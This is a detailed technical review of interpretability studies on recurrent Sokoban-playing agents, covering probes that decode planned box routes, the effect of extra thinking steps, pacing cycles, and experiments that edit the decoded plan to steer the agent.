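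For the pooled score, FAR.AI's team treated each label in turn as the one to detect, added up all the hits, false alarms and misses, and computed a single F1 from the totals. These totals probably cover only the four directions. If they also included "never", every wrong prediction would count once as a false alarm and once as a miss, so the F1 would equal plain accuracy. An accuracy of 86.4% would be worse than predicting "never" everywhere, since the outer wall alone accounts for 36 of the 100 squares. Pooled over the four directions, the Cambridge scores in the table would be about 92% and 82%, again assuming that the directions are equally common.

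That leaves a gap of about 6 points for boxes and 10 for the agent. Harder levels are a likely reason, and FAR.AI also used the exit label, which the Cambridge team found harder to decode. The extra inputs and the omission of the first five steps should have raised FAR.AI's scores. Its team also appears to have divided the data by time step rather than by level. If so, positions from one episode could be in both the training and the validation data. This would inflate the scores only slightly, because a probe with fewer than a thousand weights can gain little from the overlap.

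The Cambridge team scored its probes on 1,000 ordinary unfiltered levels, although Taufeeque and colleagues write that it used simple toy levels. It used handcrafted levels for its main interventions and many of its illustrations. FAR.AI's choice of hard levels is still an advantage, because on an easy level a box often goes straight to the nearest target, and a probe could be right even if the network had no foresight.

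### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that their box-direction probe correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. For comparison, the shortest solution of a typical unfiltered level takes only 30 steps.

The result is a kind of recall, since it measures how many of the pushes that took place had been predicted by the probe. Arrows for pushes that never happened do not lower it, so it can exceed the overall F1 of 86.4%. It also depends on long episodes, because a push can have a prediction 50 steps old only if the episode has already lasted that long. Some of these episodes will be long because the level needs many moves, and others because the agent is stuck and continues until the 120-step limit. A stuck agent may repeat the same few pushes, and one correct arrow could then match several of them. The paper does not report results for solved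 and failed levels separately.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) finds a similar horizon in a different setting, with model-free recurrent agents that forage in an open-ended world. Their position can be decoded from the recurrent state up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but the decoding only has to beat chance. An agent that tends to stay in one region would pass this test without planning a route, so the Sokoban result is stronger.

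### Could the probe be working out the answer itself?

The agent computes its state from the boards it has seen, so the state cannot contain information about later pushes that those boards lack, apart from traces of the agent's own random choices. A sufficiently powerful network given only the boards could reproduce the agent's whole computation and predict its moves as well as any probe. A good probe score therefore shows that the network has converted the board into a form from which a weighted sum can recover the direction, not that it has added information.

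It is harder to determine how much of the prediction comes from the network and how much from the probe. Suppose the 32 numbers on a box's square encoded only that the nearest target lies to the right and that the square on the box's left is free. A linear probe could combine these two facts about the present to predict "right", even though the network had stored no planned push. The raw-board probes do not rule this out, because they cannot compute which target is nearest, and that target is often outside their input. Bush and colleagues report no other control for their probes, and Taufeeque and colleagues report none for their direction probes.

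The best-known stronger control comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, the same in every sentence, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task only memorises, so the task hardly resembles the real one.

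Researchers could adapt a control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) to Sokoban. That study predicts which intermediate states of a language model help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning a state occurs, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The Sokoban version would shuffle labels among boards while keeping each label on its own square. The shuffled labels would still reflect regularities such as the rarity of pushes next to the outer wall, but they would have no connection with where the boxes are on each board.

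Neither Sokoban team reports a control of this kind. Their probes would almost certainly pass it, since 160 weights cannot memorise millions of shuffled labels. But passing would only rule out memorisation, and the more serious worry is that the probe combines simple facts. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that addresses this worry more directly. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so a representation scores better when it leaves less work for the probe.

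Three other controls would be more informative here:

- **A simple rule.** *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, compares its probes with rules of thumb suited to each task. In an online shopping task, for example, one rule ranks the available clicks by how closely their wording matches the shopper's request. In Sokoban, the rule could be to push each box along the shortest free route to its nearest target. The cases in which the agent departs from this rule would be the most revealing, and neither team reports a score for them.
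- **An untrained network.** One could run the same boards through a DRC with random weights and train probes on its activations to predict the trained agent's moves. A high score would mean that the design of the network makes the directions easy to read, whether or not it has learned anything. Bush and colleagues did probe snapshots from early in training, and the scores rose mostly in the first part of it. But each snapshot had labels from its own play, and the moves of a barely trained agent are hard to predict from anything.
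- **Positions that the agent did not choose.** *When Does Reward Teach State?* also trains probes on random play, because an agent's own play may keep it in a small set of situations. In Sokoban, random moves could set up the board before the agent takes over. A probe that relied on the agent's habits would then do worse.

Some existing evidence counts against the idea that the probe computes the predicted moves itself. A 1×1 probe reads each square separately, so it cannot make its arrows join up across squares. Yet in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows usually form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The network must have coordinated these directions, though the team does not measure how often the arrows connect. In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels predict future moves well without a trained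 probe, which makes it very unlikely that a probe computes the answer.

### A nonlinear predictor with the whole board

The year before the Cambridge paper, two of its authors worked on a test with a much stronger baseline. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained neural networks to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. One version of the predictor received the whole board and the agent's current action. The other also received the agent's inner state, which for DRC(3,3) meant the hidden states at every tick. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

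Giving the predictor the DRC's hidden state improved its accuracy moderately. So did giving it the inner state of an agent with a plain convolutional network and no memory, which the researchers had included as an example of an agent that does not plan. For MuZero, which searches with a learned model, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor received the line of play that the search had visited most. Chung and colleagues suggested that the DRC's hidden state might have helped because it contained a plan, or just because it described the board more conveniently than the raw image. They left that question to interpretability research, and the Cambridge paper then took it up.

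Their result shows that an improvement over a board-only baseline can occur in an agent without a plan. It is weaker evidence against a plan in the DRC. The target was a timed list of actions, which Bush and colleagues later failed to find. The agents had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the Cambridge agent, whose direction representations were still improving at that point.

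Chung and colleagues also marked a random empty square in blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The DRC's hidden state did not improve these predictions. This seems to conflict with the Cambridge probes, which predict fairly well whether the agent will step onto any given square, and from where. The researchers suggest that the DRC ignores the blue mark because it has no effect on reward. But the predictor's input included the marked board, so it only needed to look up the matching square in the hidden state. It may not have learned to do this from 50,000 examples. The Cambridge probe doesn't have to learn this look-up, because it always receives the numbers for the square in question. A failure to decode something can therefore be due to the decoder's design, even if the network contains the information.

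Reading the network's state may not be the best way to predict what the agent will do. Chung and colleagues ran the DRC inside an accurate learned model of the game and gave the result to a predictor, which did better than the predictor that had MuZero's plans. The advantage shrank when the model of the game was poor.

Information that a probe reads easily may also have little influence on what an agent does. In *Represented but Not Used*, language-model agents move around a partly hidden grid. Linear probes on their hidden states recover how good each of the four moves would be, but the agents do not reliably choose moves according to those values.

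## What extra thinking steps change

Researchers can also test for planning without a probe by giving the agent more time to compute before its first move. If the network works out its moves gradually, from tick to tick, it should solve more levels with the extra time. Guez and colleagues introduced this test for the DRC, and both later teams repeated it.

The experimenter holds the agent still at the start of a level for a chosen number of thinking steps and then lets it play normally. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, or 54 layers of computation in sequence, to the nine layers that normally precede the first move, but they add no information about the level. Guez et al. and Bush et al. replaced the agent's action with one that leaves it in place. FAR.AI's agent has no such action, so its team fed the network the same observation repeatedly without advancing the game.

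### The gain on medium levels

*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) is an earlier, shorter version of FAR.AI's main paper. The team tested its trained agent on all 50,000 medium validation levels, with up to 16 thinking steps. The success rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. None of the longer thinking times tested did better. By comparison, the second billion training steps raised the agent's success rate on these levels by 6.2 points.

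FAR.AI's papers give different numbers of thinking steps for the 4.7% gain in solve rate. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the gain comes from giving the network the first observation ten times, and they attribute the result to the 2019 study by Guez and colleagues. The correct number is six. The earlier FAR.AI paper reports the success rates for six steps, and its separate count of levels gained and lost at six steps gives almost the same figure. The ten probably comes from Guez and colleagues, who tried up to ten extra steps and reported a gain of about 5%.

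Guez and colleagues (2019) tested five separately trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, so the effect is not specific to one network. They also gave extra steps to an agent with an ordinary LSTM, and it did not improve, so extra steps do not help every recurrent network.

### Levels gained and levels lost

The 4.7-point gain is a balance of gains and losses. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared each level's outcome with six thinking steps to its outcome with none:

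| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without thinking | 6.87% |
| Solved both times, higher return with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return with thinking | 5.26% |
| Failed, but solved without thinking | 2.23% |
| Failed both times, same or higher return | 15.14% |
| Failed both times, lower return | 1.36% |

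The seven figures must be shares of all levels, since they add up to 100%, although the paper's text describes the first as a share of the previously unsolved levels. With thinking steps, the agent therefore solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without them, and failed about 3% of those it had solved. The thinking steps cannot have counted towards the return, since half of the levels had the same return with and without them.

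Some of these changes may be due to chance. If the agent samples its moves, a second run without thinking would also turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures. Those changes should roughly cancel out, but here about 3,400 levels changed for the better and 1,100 for the worse. Among the levels solved both times, improvements in return outnumbered losses by more than three to one. A higher return on a solved level generally means a shorter solution, so thinking also helped on levels the agent could already solve.

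Too many thinking steps can hurt performance. In one level from a collection of human-made puzzles, the FAR.AI agent succeeds with 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. One possible reason is that the board rarely stays unchanged for that long during training, so the network's memory may drift into states from which it never learned to act.

### Which levels need more thinking

FAR.AI's solver can be used to test whether the levels that need more thinking are also harder by measures independent of the agent. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the medium levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed to first solve them. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. A* also tended to expand more states on these levels, but this relationship was weak, and noisy for levels that needed few thinking steps.

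The two measures differ because A*'s workload depends heavily on its heuristic, the estimate of how many moves remain. The search must examine every reachable state whose moves so far plus estimated moves remaining total less than the length of the optimal solution. Suppose two levels both need 30 moves. If the estimate at the start is 28 for one and 12 for the other, A* will usually examine far more states on the second, because many more wrong turns have totals below 30. The length of the optimal solution does not depend on the estimate. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weak because the network uses different heuristics from their solver.

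The weak correlation is evidence that the network does not run anything like this A* search, but we can infer little from it about search in general. A search with a better estimate, or one that planned each box's route separately, would need more computation on a different set of levels. An agent that did not search at all could also produce a weak correlation.

The result for solution length has two possible explanations. Levels with longer solutions may need more thinking because the network has longer routes to work out, or they may take more attempts because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. The agent attempted each level nine times, once for each number of thinking steps tried. If some attempts succeeded by luck, levels with long solutions would tend to have their first success at a higher number of thinking steps, even if thinking had no effect. The overall gain shows that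 thinking does have an effect, but grouping levels by first success cannot separate the two explanations.

### Fewer hasty pushes

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent without extra thinking sometimes starts to carry out a quick plan for some of the boxes before it has found a place for the rest. It then pushes a box onto the wrong target, or into the way of another box, and the level becomes unsolvable.

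To test this, they measured how many steps the agent took to get the first, second, third and fourth box onto a target. Over all levels, thinking made every box arrive sooner. But on the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps and failed without them, the first three boxes arrived later after thinking, as one would expect if the agent had been placing them too hastily.

The average time for the fourth box fell on these levels, which fits the idea that a patient start leads to a quicker finish. This part of the evidence is weaker because the average without thinking steps comes from an unusual minority of episodes. The agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps, so a fourth box could have reached a target only if another box had been pushed off one in the meantime.

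One of the paper's case studies shows a hasty push on a level with four boxes, A to D, and their targets, a to d. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right and then goes back to push A onto a. By then it can no longer get B to b. It places C and D, then stays mostly still with B left over. After six thinking steps, it pushes A onto a first, which leaves room for B, and solves the level. The mistake was the order of the pushes, which the box-direction labels do not record.

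In another level, thinking makes the agent slower. Without thinking, it moves C part of the way, places A and B, and then places C and D on its way back down. After thinking, it starts with B and has to walk back to A before moving on to C and D. It solves the level either way, but the extra walk lowers its return. The team chose these illustrations from the first ten examples in each category, so they don't show what usually happens.

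The rewards suggest why training did not teach the agent to wait on every level, even though hasty play loses so many medium levels. With FAR.AI's rewards and the discount of 0.97 per step, solving a typical 30-step level instead of failing it is worth roughly 6 points at the start of the episode. Six idle steps lose about 0.56 points in penalties alone, and they also delay every later reward. Waiting on every level would therefore have to turn failure into success on at least one level in ten to raise the average reward. The finished agent fails fewer than one in a hundred of the unfiltered levels used for training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue, without this calculation, that an agent with limited computation may get more reward on average by acting quickly and accepting some failures. An agent that could tell which levels need thought would do better still, and theirs does seem to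 make some thinking time for itself by walking in cycles.

### Longer corridors need more thinking

Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels in which the obvious first push always makes the level unsolvable. The sketch below illustrates this with two boxes, where `#` is a wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the agent.

```
  ##########
  #   ######
  #   ######
  # @$.  $.#
  #   ######
  ##########
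```

The agent can earn a point at once by pushing the nearer box right, onto the target at the mouth of the corridor. But this box then blocks the only way in, so the agent can never place the box at the far end. To solve the level, it has to walk round and push the nearer box up, out of the way. It can then enter the corridor, place the far box, and come back for the nearer one.

The team made versions of each level with corridors of different lengths and gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps. The number of steps that it needed to solve at least half of the levels rose steadily:

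| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about two details of this experiment, though neither affects the trend. It describes corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, but gives the second length as 4 when it reports the results. This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper mentions no other set of that length. It also describes eight original levels, which the team reflected and rotated. Eight orientations of each would make 64 levels, but the text and the results figure's caption both give 80, which would fit ten originals.

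These levels are a better test than the comparison with solution lengths, because the corridor changes while the rest of the problem stays essentially the same. They also count against a simpler explanation of the thinking effect. The network's memory starts each episode blank, and a few extra steps might help just by giving it time to settle. If so, one or two steps should help about equally whatever the length of the corridor.

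With each additional thinking step, or three ticks, the network can handle corridors about four squares longer, so the relevant computation advances by between one and two squares per tick. This fits the later finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that certain convolutional weights in FAR.AI's network lengthen a planned path by a few squares per tick.

The agent's need for three thinking steps suggests that the computation follows the corridor's path, because information could cross the board faster than that. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit into an 8×8 area, so its far end is never more than seven rows or columns from its entrance. A 3×3 convolution can carry information one square in any direction, including diagonally and through walls, and the network applies nine layers of them before its first move. Information about the far box could therefore reach the entrance in time for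 that move.

Pictures of the decoded plans are consistent with this. In five levels with the longest corridor, the team used its agent-direction probe to decode the agent's planned path. After the first three ticks, all five plans were to step straight into the nearer box and push it onto the target. Over the following thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearer box aside. The agent failed all five levels without thinking steps and solved all five with five steps. The team selected these examples and decoded them from different layers, so they illustrate the process but don't measure how often it happens.

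In a related set of 200 levels, with corridors of various lengths, the agent started one square further from the nearer box. It solved none of these levels without extra thinking steps and the large majority with enough of them. Bush and colleagues also got the agent to solve many of these levels without extra steps by editing its plan.

### How the decoded plan changes

Bush and colleagues tested whether plans generally improve during thinking by giving the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. They applied their probes after each of the 15 ticks and compared the decoded directions with what the agent did later. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both box and agent directions in all three layers.

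During ordinary play, the labels change with every move. During the extra thinking steps the agent stands still, so the labels are the same at all 15 ticks, and any change in the score must come from the network's state. However, the team trained its probes on activations from the last tick of each step, so a low score at the first or second tick might partly mean that the network stores its plan a little differently in the middle of a step. Comparing only ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 would avoid this problem.

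In the May 2025 revision of FAR.AI's paper, the team also found that the F1 of its box-direction probe, which measures agreement with the agent's later moves, rises with thinking. The team added a measure that does not depend on those moves, the total length of the chains formed by following the decoded arrows from each box. This length increased during thinking, which suggests that the network was extending its routes. A longer chain is not necessarily better, since a detour is longer than a direct route. But if the network had been adding arrows at random, the agreement with later moves should have fallen as the chains grew.

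Bush and colleagues take the rising F1 as a sign that the agent's plans improve. But because the labels come from the agent's own behaviour, the score would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a bad route. This probably happened on many of the 2.23% of levels that FAR.AI's agent solved without extra thinking steps but failed with them.

The claim that plans improve must therefore rest on the solve rate. With no new information, the same network solves more of the same levels after thinking and often finds shorter solutions to the others. The probe results suggest a likely explanation, since the stored routes change over the same ticks. The link between these changes and the improvement is clearest in the corridor levels, where the decoded plan switches from a push that loses the level to one that lets the agent solve it.

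### When the effect appears in training

Neither the FAR.AI nor the Cambridge agent received extra thinking steps during training, so the ability to use them must be a by-product of learning to play. This ability appears early. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps to success with none at many points in training. On medium levels, the difference was already large after 70 million steps of training, about 3.5% of the full run.

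Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps, a fifth of its training, and tested each copy on 1,000 medium levels with and without five thinking steps. Copies gained more from thinking when their box and agent directions were easier to decode, and when their decoded plans improved more between the first tick and the fifteenth. The decodable plans and the benefit from thinking developed over the same period.

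This is weaker evidence of a connection than it may seem, because nearly everything about an agent improves early in training. The counting method may also strengthen the correlation. According to the paper's appendix, the team counted levels that the agent failed by default and solved with thinking, apparently without subtracting levels that it solved by default and failed with thinking. In FAR.AI's data for the fully trained agent, the same method would give a gain of 6.87 points instead of 4.64. An agent that solves a third of medium levels can have many more lucky successes than one that solves almost none. Some of the apparent gain from thinking would therefore grow with general skill, whether or not the agent used the time to plan.

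Later in training, FAR.AI's agent benefited less and less from extra thinking steps on medium levels, while the benefit on hard levels kept growing. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training discourages the effect on easier levels, as the agent's quick judgements improve and it learns to choose for itself when to take extra time.

Part of the decline could also be a ceiling effect. The agent failed 52% of the medium levels after 100 million training steps but only 23% at the end. Even if extra thinking steps had always let it solve the same share of the levels it otherwise failed, the gain in percentage points would have fallen by more than half. The shrinking gain on medium levels therefore does not show that the network became worse at using extra thinking steps. The hard levels left much more room for improvement, since the agent still failed 57% of them at the end of training.

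## Pacing at the start of a level

Without thinking steps, FAR.AI's agent sometimes walks a few squares away and back before it starts pushing boxes, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. In one medium level, it goes back and forth between the same few squares several times before it touches a box. With six thinking steps, it walks straight to the first box and solves the level faster. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, describes the agent as pacing around as if "buying time".

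To count such episodes, the team defines a cycle as any sequence of steps that returns the agent and every box to where they started. This covers slightly more than pacing. Walking into a wall is a one-step cycle, because nothing moves. A cycle can also include pushes, but only if it lasts at least ten steps, because the agent has to push the box back and walk round it twice.

### What a cycle costs

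Pacing is puzzling because it lowers the agent's reward. The agent sees the whole board from the start, so walking around reveals nothing new, and the position is no better when it returns.

As an illustration, take a cycle of four steps, such as a walk round a 2×2 block of floor. With FAR.AI's penalty of 0.1 per step, it costs 0.4 points. It also delays everything that follows by four steps, and with a discount of 0.97 per step this shrinks all later reward by about 11%, since $0.97^4 \approx 0.885$. If $V$ is the discounted return that the agent can expect by acting at once, and $V'$ is what it can expect from the same position after the cycle, the cycle pays for itself when

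$$0.885\,V' - 0.38 > V,$$

where 0.38 is the discounted value of the four penalties. An agent that expects 3 points by acting at once would have to expect more than 3.8 after pacing. Solving a typical 30-step level is worth roughly 6 points more than failing it, so the cycle would have to raise the chance of success by about 14 percentage points, or else lead to a shorter solution. With the penalty of 0.01 that Guez and colleagues print, the same four steps would cost only 0.04 points, but the discount would cost just as much.

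### How training could reward it

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyses this kind of trade-off mathematically. In their model, the agent's situation consists of an environment state $s$ and a "thought state" $\tau$. A thought action changes only $\tau$, earns no reward and uses up a step.

They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Taking $k$ of them first would multiply the value of acting by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, so the agent does better to act at once. But an agent that is still learning may act well in one thought state and badly in another. Training can then favour a thought action leading from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ if $\gamma\, v(s,\tau')$ is greater than the value of every ordinary action in $(s,\tau)$. The agent should stop thinking when the gain from another thought action no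 longer makes up for the discount.

In the DRC, the recurrent memory acts as the thought state. A perfect network would find the best move in its first three ticks and never pace, but this one often needs more ticks. It has no separate thought actions, but ordinary moves can act as thought actions because its memory changes at every step, whatever the agent does. Hanna and Corrado saw something similar in a small grid world. They pre-trained a network to walk to either of two corners and then removed its thought actions. The network could still trigger one of these learned behaviours with ordinary moves, since after two or three moves down it tended to continue to the lower right corner.

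Their proofs assume that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might choose to think just to delay a penalty. FAR.AI's agent can't gain this way because it receives the penalty on every step of a cycle.

An agent can also plan while it walks somewhere useful. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained other recurrent Sokoban networks, which run through their layers only once per step and carry their memory forward. They probed a two-layer and a four-layer network for the agent's future moves. The probes initially recovered fewer of these moves from the two-layer network, but it caught up over the next few steps, and the two networks performed almost equally well. The study does not examine pacing, but it suggests that pacing should be useful when the agent starts next to a box and has to waste steps to get time to plan. If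 the nearest box is several steps away, the agent can work out its plan on the way there. One could check this by counting cycles at different starting distances from the nearest box.

### When the agent paces

On the medium validation levels, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles, most of which began in the first five steps. If the count covers all 50,000 levels, that is about one cycle for every three or four levels. The team merged overlapping cycles so that an agent that walks from A to B to C and back the same way, returning to both B and A, would count as making one cycle.

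The team also excludes cycles that begin after the last time the agent places a box. A solved level ends then, so the rule affects only failed levels, where the agent has usually caused a deadlock and may walk in circles until the time limit for reasons unrelated to planning. These cycles could easily outnumber the others. The agent fails about 11,700 of the 50,000 levels, so just one such cycle on each would nearly double the count. The rule probably misses some of them, since an agent that traps its first box may pace before it places the other three.

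If the agent paces to gain time, it should pace when its plan is unfinished, and the plan should develop while it paces. The team tested both predictions with the box-direction probe, comparing steps in cycles with steps from the same stage of other episodes in which the agent was not in a cycle.

| | In cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
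| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The first row shows that the stored box routes agree much less well with what the agent eventually does when a cycle begins than at the comparison steps. The comparison steps come from different levels, so part of the gap may arise because levels with cycles are harder. That explanation would still fit the idea that the agent paces when it has not yet found a good plan.

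Taufeeque and colleagues emphasise that plans change 60% faster during cycles, which matches the figures for hard levels. The faster gains are less informative than they look, because a plan with an F1 of 51.1% has more room to improve than one with 68.1%. In both cases, the gain per step is about 2% of the distance to a perfect score. The network performs three ticks per step whether or not the agent is pacing, so there is no reason for pacing to speed up the computation. The figures suggest that a poor plan improves by more points per step than a good one, and that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor.

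The difference in plan length is also hard to interpret, because each push shortens a box's decoded route by one square and only the comparison steps include pushes. If a third of those steps were pushes, this alone would account for about half of the difference between 2.03 and 1.37. The rise in F1 is easier to interpret because the box-direction labels stay fixed during a cycle without pushes, as they do during thinking steps.

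### Replacing cycles with thinking steps

If the agent paces because it needs computation, it should pace less when it can do that computation without moving. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared.

This result is hard to explain if the cycles are random slips. An agent that occasionally samples a bad move and then corrects it should do so about as often after thinking as before. Such slips should also occur throughout the episode. If spread evenly over 40 steps, only one in eight would start in the first five.

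The team also replaced individual cycles with thinking steps wherever they occurred. When the agent was about to begin a cycle of *N* steps, they held it in place for *N* thinking steps and then let it continue. In 86.74% of cases, it did not start a cycle on the next step, and in 82.39% it did not start one during the next *N* steps. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues take the 82.39% result as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan.

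The figure alone is weaker evidence than that, because cycles are rare at any given step. If they were random mistakes, most of them would also disappear when the experimenters reran the same moment. The agent's later behavior is more informative. In at least 60% of levels, it went through exactly the same states for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle.

The board is the same at the start and end of a cycle, but the agent walks the cycle the first time and proceeds with the level the second time. Unless it samples its moves at random, only its memory can explain the change. The replacement experiment shows that when the agent stands still instead, its memory usually reaches a state that leads to the same later moves. What the agent sees on its walk therefore seems to matter little, and the extra ticks can be enough. In the remaining levels, the agent's path diverged within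 30 steps. This doesn't necessarily mean that it played worse, since many levels allow the boxes to be moved in more than one order.

Another useful control would replace a long cycle with a single thinking step. If one step removed the cycle just as often and led to the same later moves, the agent would not have needed most of the time it spent walking.

### Making it cheaper to stand still

These experiments show that thinking steps can replace cycles in the finished agent, but not why training produced the cycles. To study this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could choose a NOOP, an action that leaves the agent in place and carries a lower penalty than a move. By their definition, a NOOP is itself a one-step cycle.

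If training rewards the extra computation, reducing the penalty for a NOOP should teach the agents to stand still instead of walking in circles. The change should have little effect on the cycles if they are accidents. The results supported the first prediction, because as the penalty fell, NOOPs made up more of the steps that the agents spent in cycles, while the total number of such steps stayed about the same.

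A smaller penalty for NOOPs gives agents only a limited incentive to wait longer, because delay also discounts their later reward. An agent that expects 4.5 points from a level loses about 0.1 to the penalty and 0.13 to discounting with each step of delay. Removing the NOOP penalty entirely would therefore cut the loss by less than half, and the team's NOOPs still carried a penalty. A roughly constant total is compatible with agents that need a certain amount of time and get it in whatever way loses the least reward.

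The solve rate complicates this interpretation, because it fell from about 70% to about 60% in these runs. The agents with a lower NOOP penalty were worse at the game, and some of their waiting may reflect that weakness. The lower penalty may also have contributed to the weakness. An agent that is stuck from step 20 until step 120 normally loses about 1.7 points in discounted penalties, but with the lower NOOP penalty it can avoid part of this loss by standing still, so training gives it less reason to avoid deadlocks. Excluding cycles after the last placed box is therefore especially important here, because the count would otherwise include many NOOPs from agents that had nothing left to do.

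### Accident, indecision or choice

Some cycles are probably accidents. A quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps, and about one in eight replaced cycles was followed immediately by another cycle. The network may have needed more time on these levels, but the figures don't rule out mistakes. The F1 gains inside and outside cycles also overlap widely, even though their averages differ clearly, so the gain during a particular cycle cannot show whether the agent needed that cycle.

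Indecision is harder to separate from useful thinking. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built by hand, a single box is next to its target and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. The agent takes three steps to the right, walks back to the start and then goes left. It loses 0.6 points in penalties during this six-step cycle and gains nothing.

Most of the evidence that the agent paces to gain time to compute would look the same if the agent were merely undecided. An undecided agent's plan would be unsettled at the start of a cycle and settle over the following ticks. Thinking steps would let the plan settle without any walking, and training could teach the agent to stand still in the meantime. The two explanations differ in whether the delay improves the outcome. It does not on the hand-built level. On the medium levels, extra computation at the start raises the success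 rate, so delay must often help there, though this gain comes from thinking steps added to whatever pacing the agent already does. A more direct test would be to stop the agent from returning to earlier states and see whether it fails more levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network uses more computation "deliberately". They looked for a sign of this by testing whether the network represents its own pacing, using a probe that predicts whether the agent is currently in a cycle. The probe reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always guessing "yes". They conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

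The baseline shows how rare the label is. If a share $p$ of all steps lies in cycles, always guessing "yes" gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.128, \qquad p \approx 0.07.$$

An F1 of 31% is therefore better than chance, but far below the 86.4% of the team's box-direction probe. The test was also poorly suited to early pacing, because the team's probe data leave out the first five steps of every episode, when most cycles begin. The pacing probe had to rely mainly on later cycles, which are less likely to serve planning. An agent is also in a cycle only if it later returns to an earlier state, so the probe could succeed only if the network already contained information about that return.

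The team's later work gives another reason to doubt that the network compares the penalty for waiting with the benefit. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations storing the agent's routes reflect neither the penalty per step nor the length of the plan. If the network makes this comparison, it probably does so elsewhere.

Training can reward pacing without any such calculation. The agent would only need a habit of moving harmlessly until one of the stored routes is strong enough to determine its next push. On levels where an early push would cause a deadlock, an agent with this habit would get more reward than one that pushed at once, even if nothing in its memory represented the decision to wait.

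## Changing the decoded plan to change the agent's actions

The probes show that the network stores box routes long before the agent pushes the boxes, but the agent could be choosing its moves by other means. For example, the network's value head estimates the reward still to come, which depends on how many more steps the agent will take. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict this estimate almost perfectly from activations averaged over the whole board, probably because those activations reflect the number of squares the agent will step on. The network could therefore have learned to store routes for the value head, even if the policy head does not use them.

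Both teams changed the stored directions while the agent played. Their results for the agent's own path look contradictory. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in up to 98.8% of their test levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues produced the intended move only 7.1% of the time.

### A two-part test

Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires both prediction and control. The probes' scores measure prediction. To demonstrate control, an edit must change the agent's behaviour to match the probe's new reading. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough, since damaging the network at random would also cause one.

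A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The network may keep several copies of a direction, so changing one has little effect. The probe may also put weight on activations that only correlate with the stored direction. A low control score therefore doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited the cell state of one layer at a time. To make a square read as class *k*, they added the probe's vector for that class to the square's 32 numbers:

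$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This raises the probe's score for class *k* from $w_k^{\top} g$ to $w_k^{\top} g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. The increase does not depend on the original score. The score for any other class *j* changes by $w_j^{\top} w_k$.

The team built 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels, in which all the boxes and targets are in one region that the agent can reach by a short path or a long one. The sketch below shows an example with a single box, where `#` is a wall, `$` the box, `.` the target and `@` the agent.

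```
  #########
  #@xxx   #
  #v### $.#
  # ###   #
  #       #
  #########
```

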